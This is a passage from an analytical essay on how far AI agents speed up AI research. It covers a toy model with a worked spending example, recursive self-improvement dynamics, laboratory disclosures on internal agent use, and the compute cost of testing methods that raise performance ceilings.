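As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, r_H 0.02 and r_A 0.5, with spending in thousands of dollars. This gives the following share of apples picked:

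| Budget | Person alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| $2,000 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| $4,750 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| $10,000 | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| $20,000 | 33.0% | 10.0% |

The expenditure horizon is $4,750. Spending another $4,750 on the agent adds only 0.8 percentage points, while spending another $4,750 on a person working alone would add 8.2. An agent can therefore match a person at one budget but fall behind when both budgets double. The cheapest plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar spent on it would add no more than a dollar spent on a person, and then switch to the person, which in this example happens at about $1,960.

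A fixed agent has a ceiling, as a training method does. Spending more brings the agent's share of the apples closer to λ but never past it, and a more capable agent has a higher λ. The model therefore predicts a jump in progress whenever such an agent arrives, followed by a return to the human pace. In most other models of automated research, better AI permanently speeds up progress.

METR's experiment only partly fits the model. The two oldest AI models stopped improving early, as it predicts, but the newer ones kept gaining roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their spending. These returns diminish but, as with training curves, they don't show whether there is a limit. Cunningham and Shetty also give inconsistent estimates of the agents' reach in March 2026, a week of professional work in one place and a month in another. By METR's figures, a gain of 1 to 1.5 per cent corresponds to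 only two or three working days. But METR's starting point already included some work by agents, and the model predicts lower gains in that case.

To model recursive improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller as it picks more apples. Suppose picking an additional share of the apples raises its height by β times that share, and f is the density of apples at its current height. A small rise in height then leads to a further rise βf times as large. The rises keep growing if βf is 1.2, but if it is 0.8, an initial rise of 1 centimetre leads to only 5 centimetres in total. Recursive improvement can therefore stall at a height where apples are sparse, even if there are many more above it.

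The model omits an important effect, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. A discovery by people can create new low apples (easy improvements). Once somebody had invented Muon, for instance, its learning rate, number of repetitions and weight decay needed tuning, which agents are good at. Agents could then keep contributing between releases of new AI models, and progress would look smoother than the model predicts.

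The agents' reach can also rise quickly. Early in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, described AI as very good at solving the easiest open problems. By November AI systems had refuted SETH and determined the exponent of matrix multiplication. Such a jump fits the model, but it means that any estimate of the agents' reach made in the spring is a poor guide to their reach at the end of the year.

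### What the laboratories disclose

Published experiments cover only a small part of what AI companies do with their own models. Company disclosures cover more, but most measure activity instead of improvements in methods.

By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code are not necessarily more useful work. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration is the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic thinks the true value was somewhat lower. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much merged code implies that coding agents make individual researchers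 more than twice as productive. A gain between two- and fourfold is plausible, but these figures don't measure it directly.

OpenAI reports that the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents grew 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI notes that such measures of adoption don't by themselves measure research progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 working days, of eight hours each, for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at public prices. Willison (2026) estimates from the company's chart that this figure was about $150 in June, and guesses that it jumped when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Running time and inference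 spending don't measure how much useful work the agents did.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research, but OpenAI's compute supply had grown a lot too, and the data don't separate the two causes.

By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still provided much of the direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

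Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor decision, and asked several models what to do next without showing them the outcome. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The result shows that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had decided poorly.

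Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges the model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It describes the model's effect on internal research speed as in line with existing trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this. On 5 November, METR also published an assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to.

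These disclosures omit the figures needed to determine how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI systems. If companies also sorted those advances by kind, outsiders could see whether AI systems are raising ceilings or mainly making existing methods more efficient.

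### Ceiling gains and the cost of checking

Anthropic's experiment on supervision comes closest to a ceiling gain. AI agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

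A better training method lets the strong model perform better with the same weak supervisor, which resembles a higher ceiling. But 97 per cent is a score in one set-up, not a fitted limit. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is weak evidence that the method would raise their limit.

In 2021 an evolutionary search at Google, which didn't use a language model, found a Transformer variant called Primer whose advantage over the standard design grew with compute. One of its changes, squaring the output of a common activation function, later became part of the NanoGPT speedrun. Primer's growing advantage is an efficiency gain and doesn't show a higher ceiling.

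The tests that agents usually work on can't distinguish methods that need less compute from methods that have a higher ceiling. Autoresearch fixes the compute of each trial, and the speedrun fixes the target loss. A method with a higher ceiling but a slow start, like the one in the first section's worked example, would do worse on both tests, and the agent would discard it.

Testing for a ceiling can take far more compute. One autoresearch trial takes about 0.08 chip-hours, and the eight speedrun runs that METR asked agents to do for promising ideas take about 1.5. Khatri and colleagues' long reinforcement-learning runs took 16,000 chip-hours for each variant. An agent that tested 700 changes this way would need 11.2 million chip-hours, four times what DeepSeek used to train V3. If only 3 per cent of the changes helped, as in autoresearch, almost all of that compute would go to changes that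 didn't help.

The difficulty of testing ideas is probably not the whole explanation. People and agents can test ideas equally easily on the speedrun, yet people invented Muon and, as recently as January 2026, a new form of attention, while the agents in METR's test mostly adjusted settings. This suggests that the models of mid-2026 lacked deep ideas as well as easy ways to test them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because METR gave each agent five days, while the human record draws on 38 contributors over two years.

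The following autumn, however, AI systems found deep and original arguments in mathematics, where a proof checker can easily confirm a result. If newer models can do the same in machine learning, the difficulty of checking results would become the main obstacle to finding improvements that raise the ceiling.

Researchers could test this directly on ceilings that take little compute to estimate. Kim and colleagues estimated one with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens of text. Training the largest model for ten passes over that text takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly five hours on one B200 at 40 per cent utilisation. A researcher could give agents this task and score them on the fitted limit instead of the loss at one budget. The agents might not need a deep idea, because Kim and colleagues got most of their improvement for single models by raising the weight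 decay, a kind of setting that agents already tune well.
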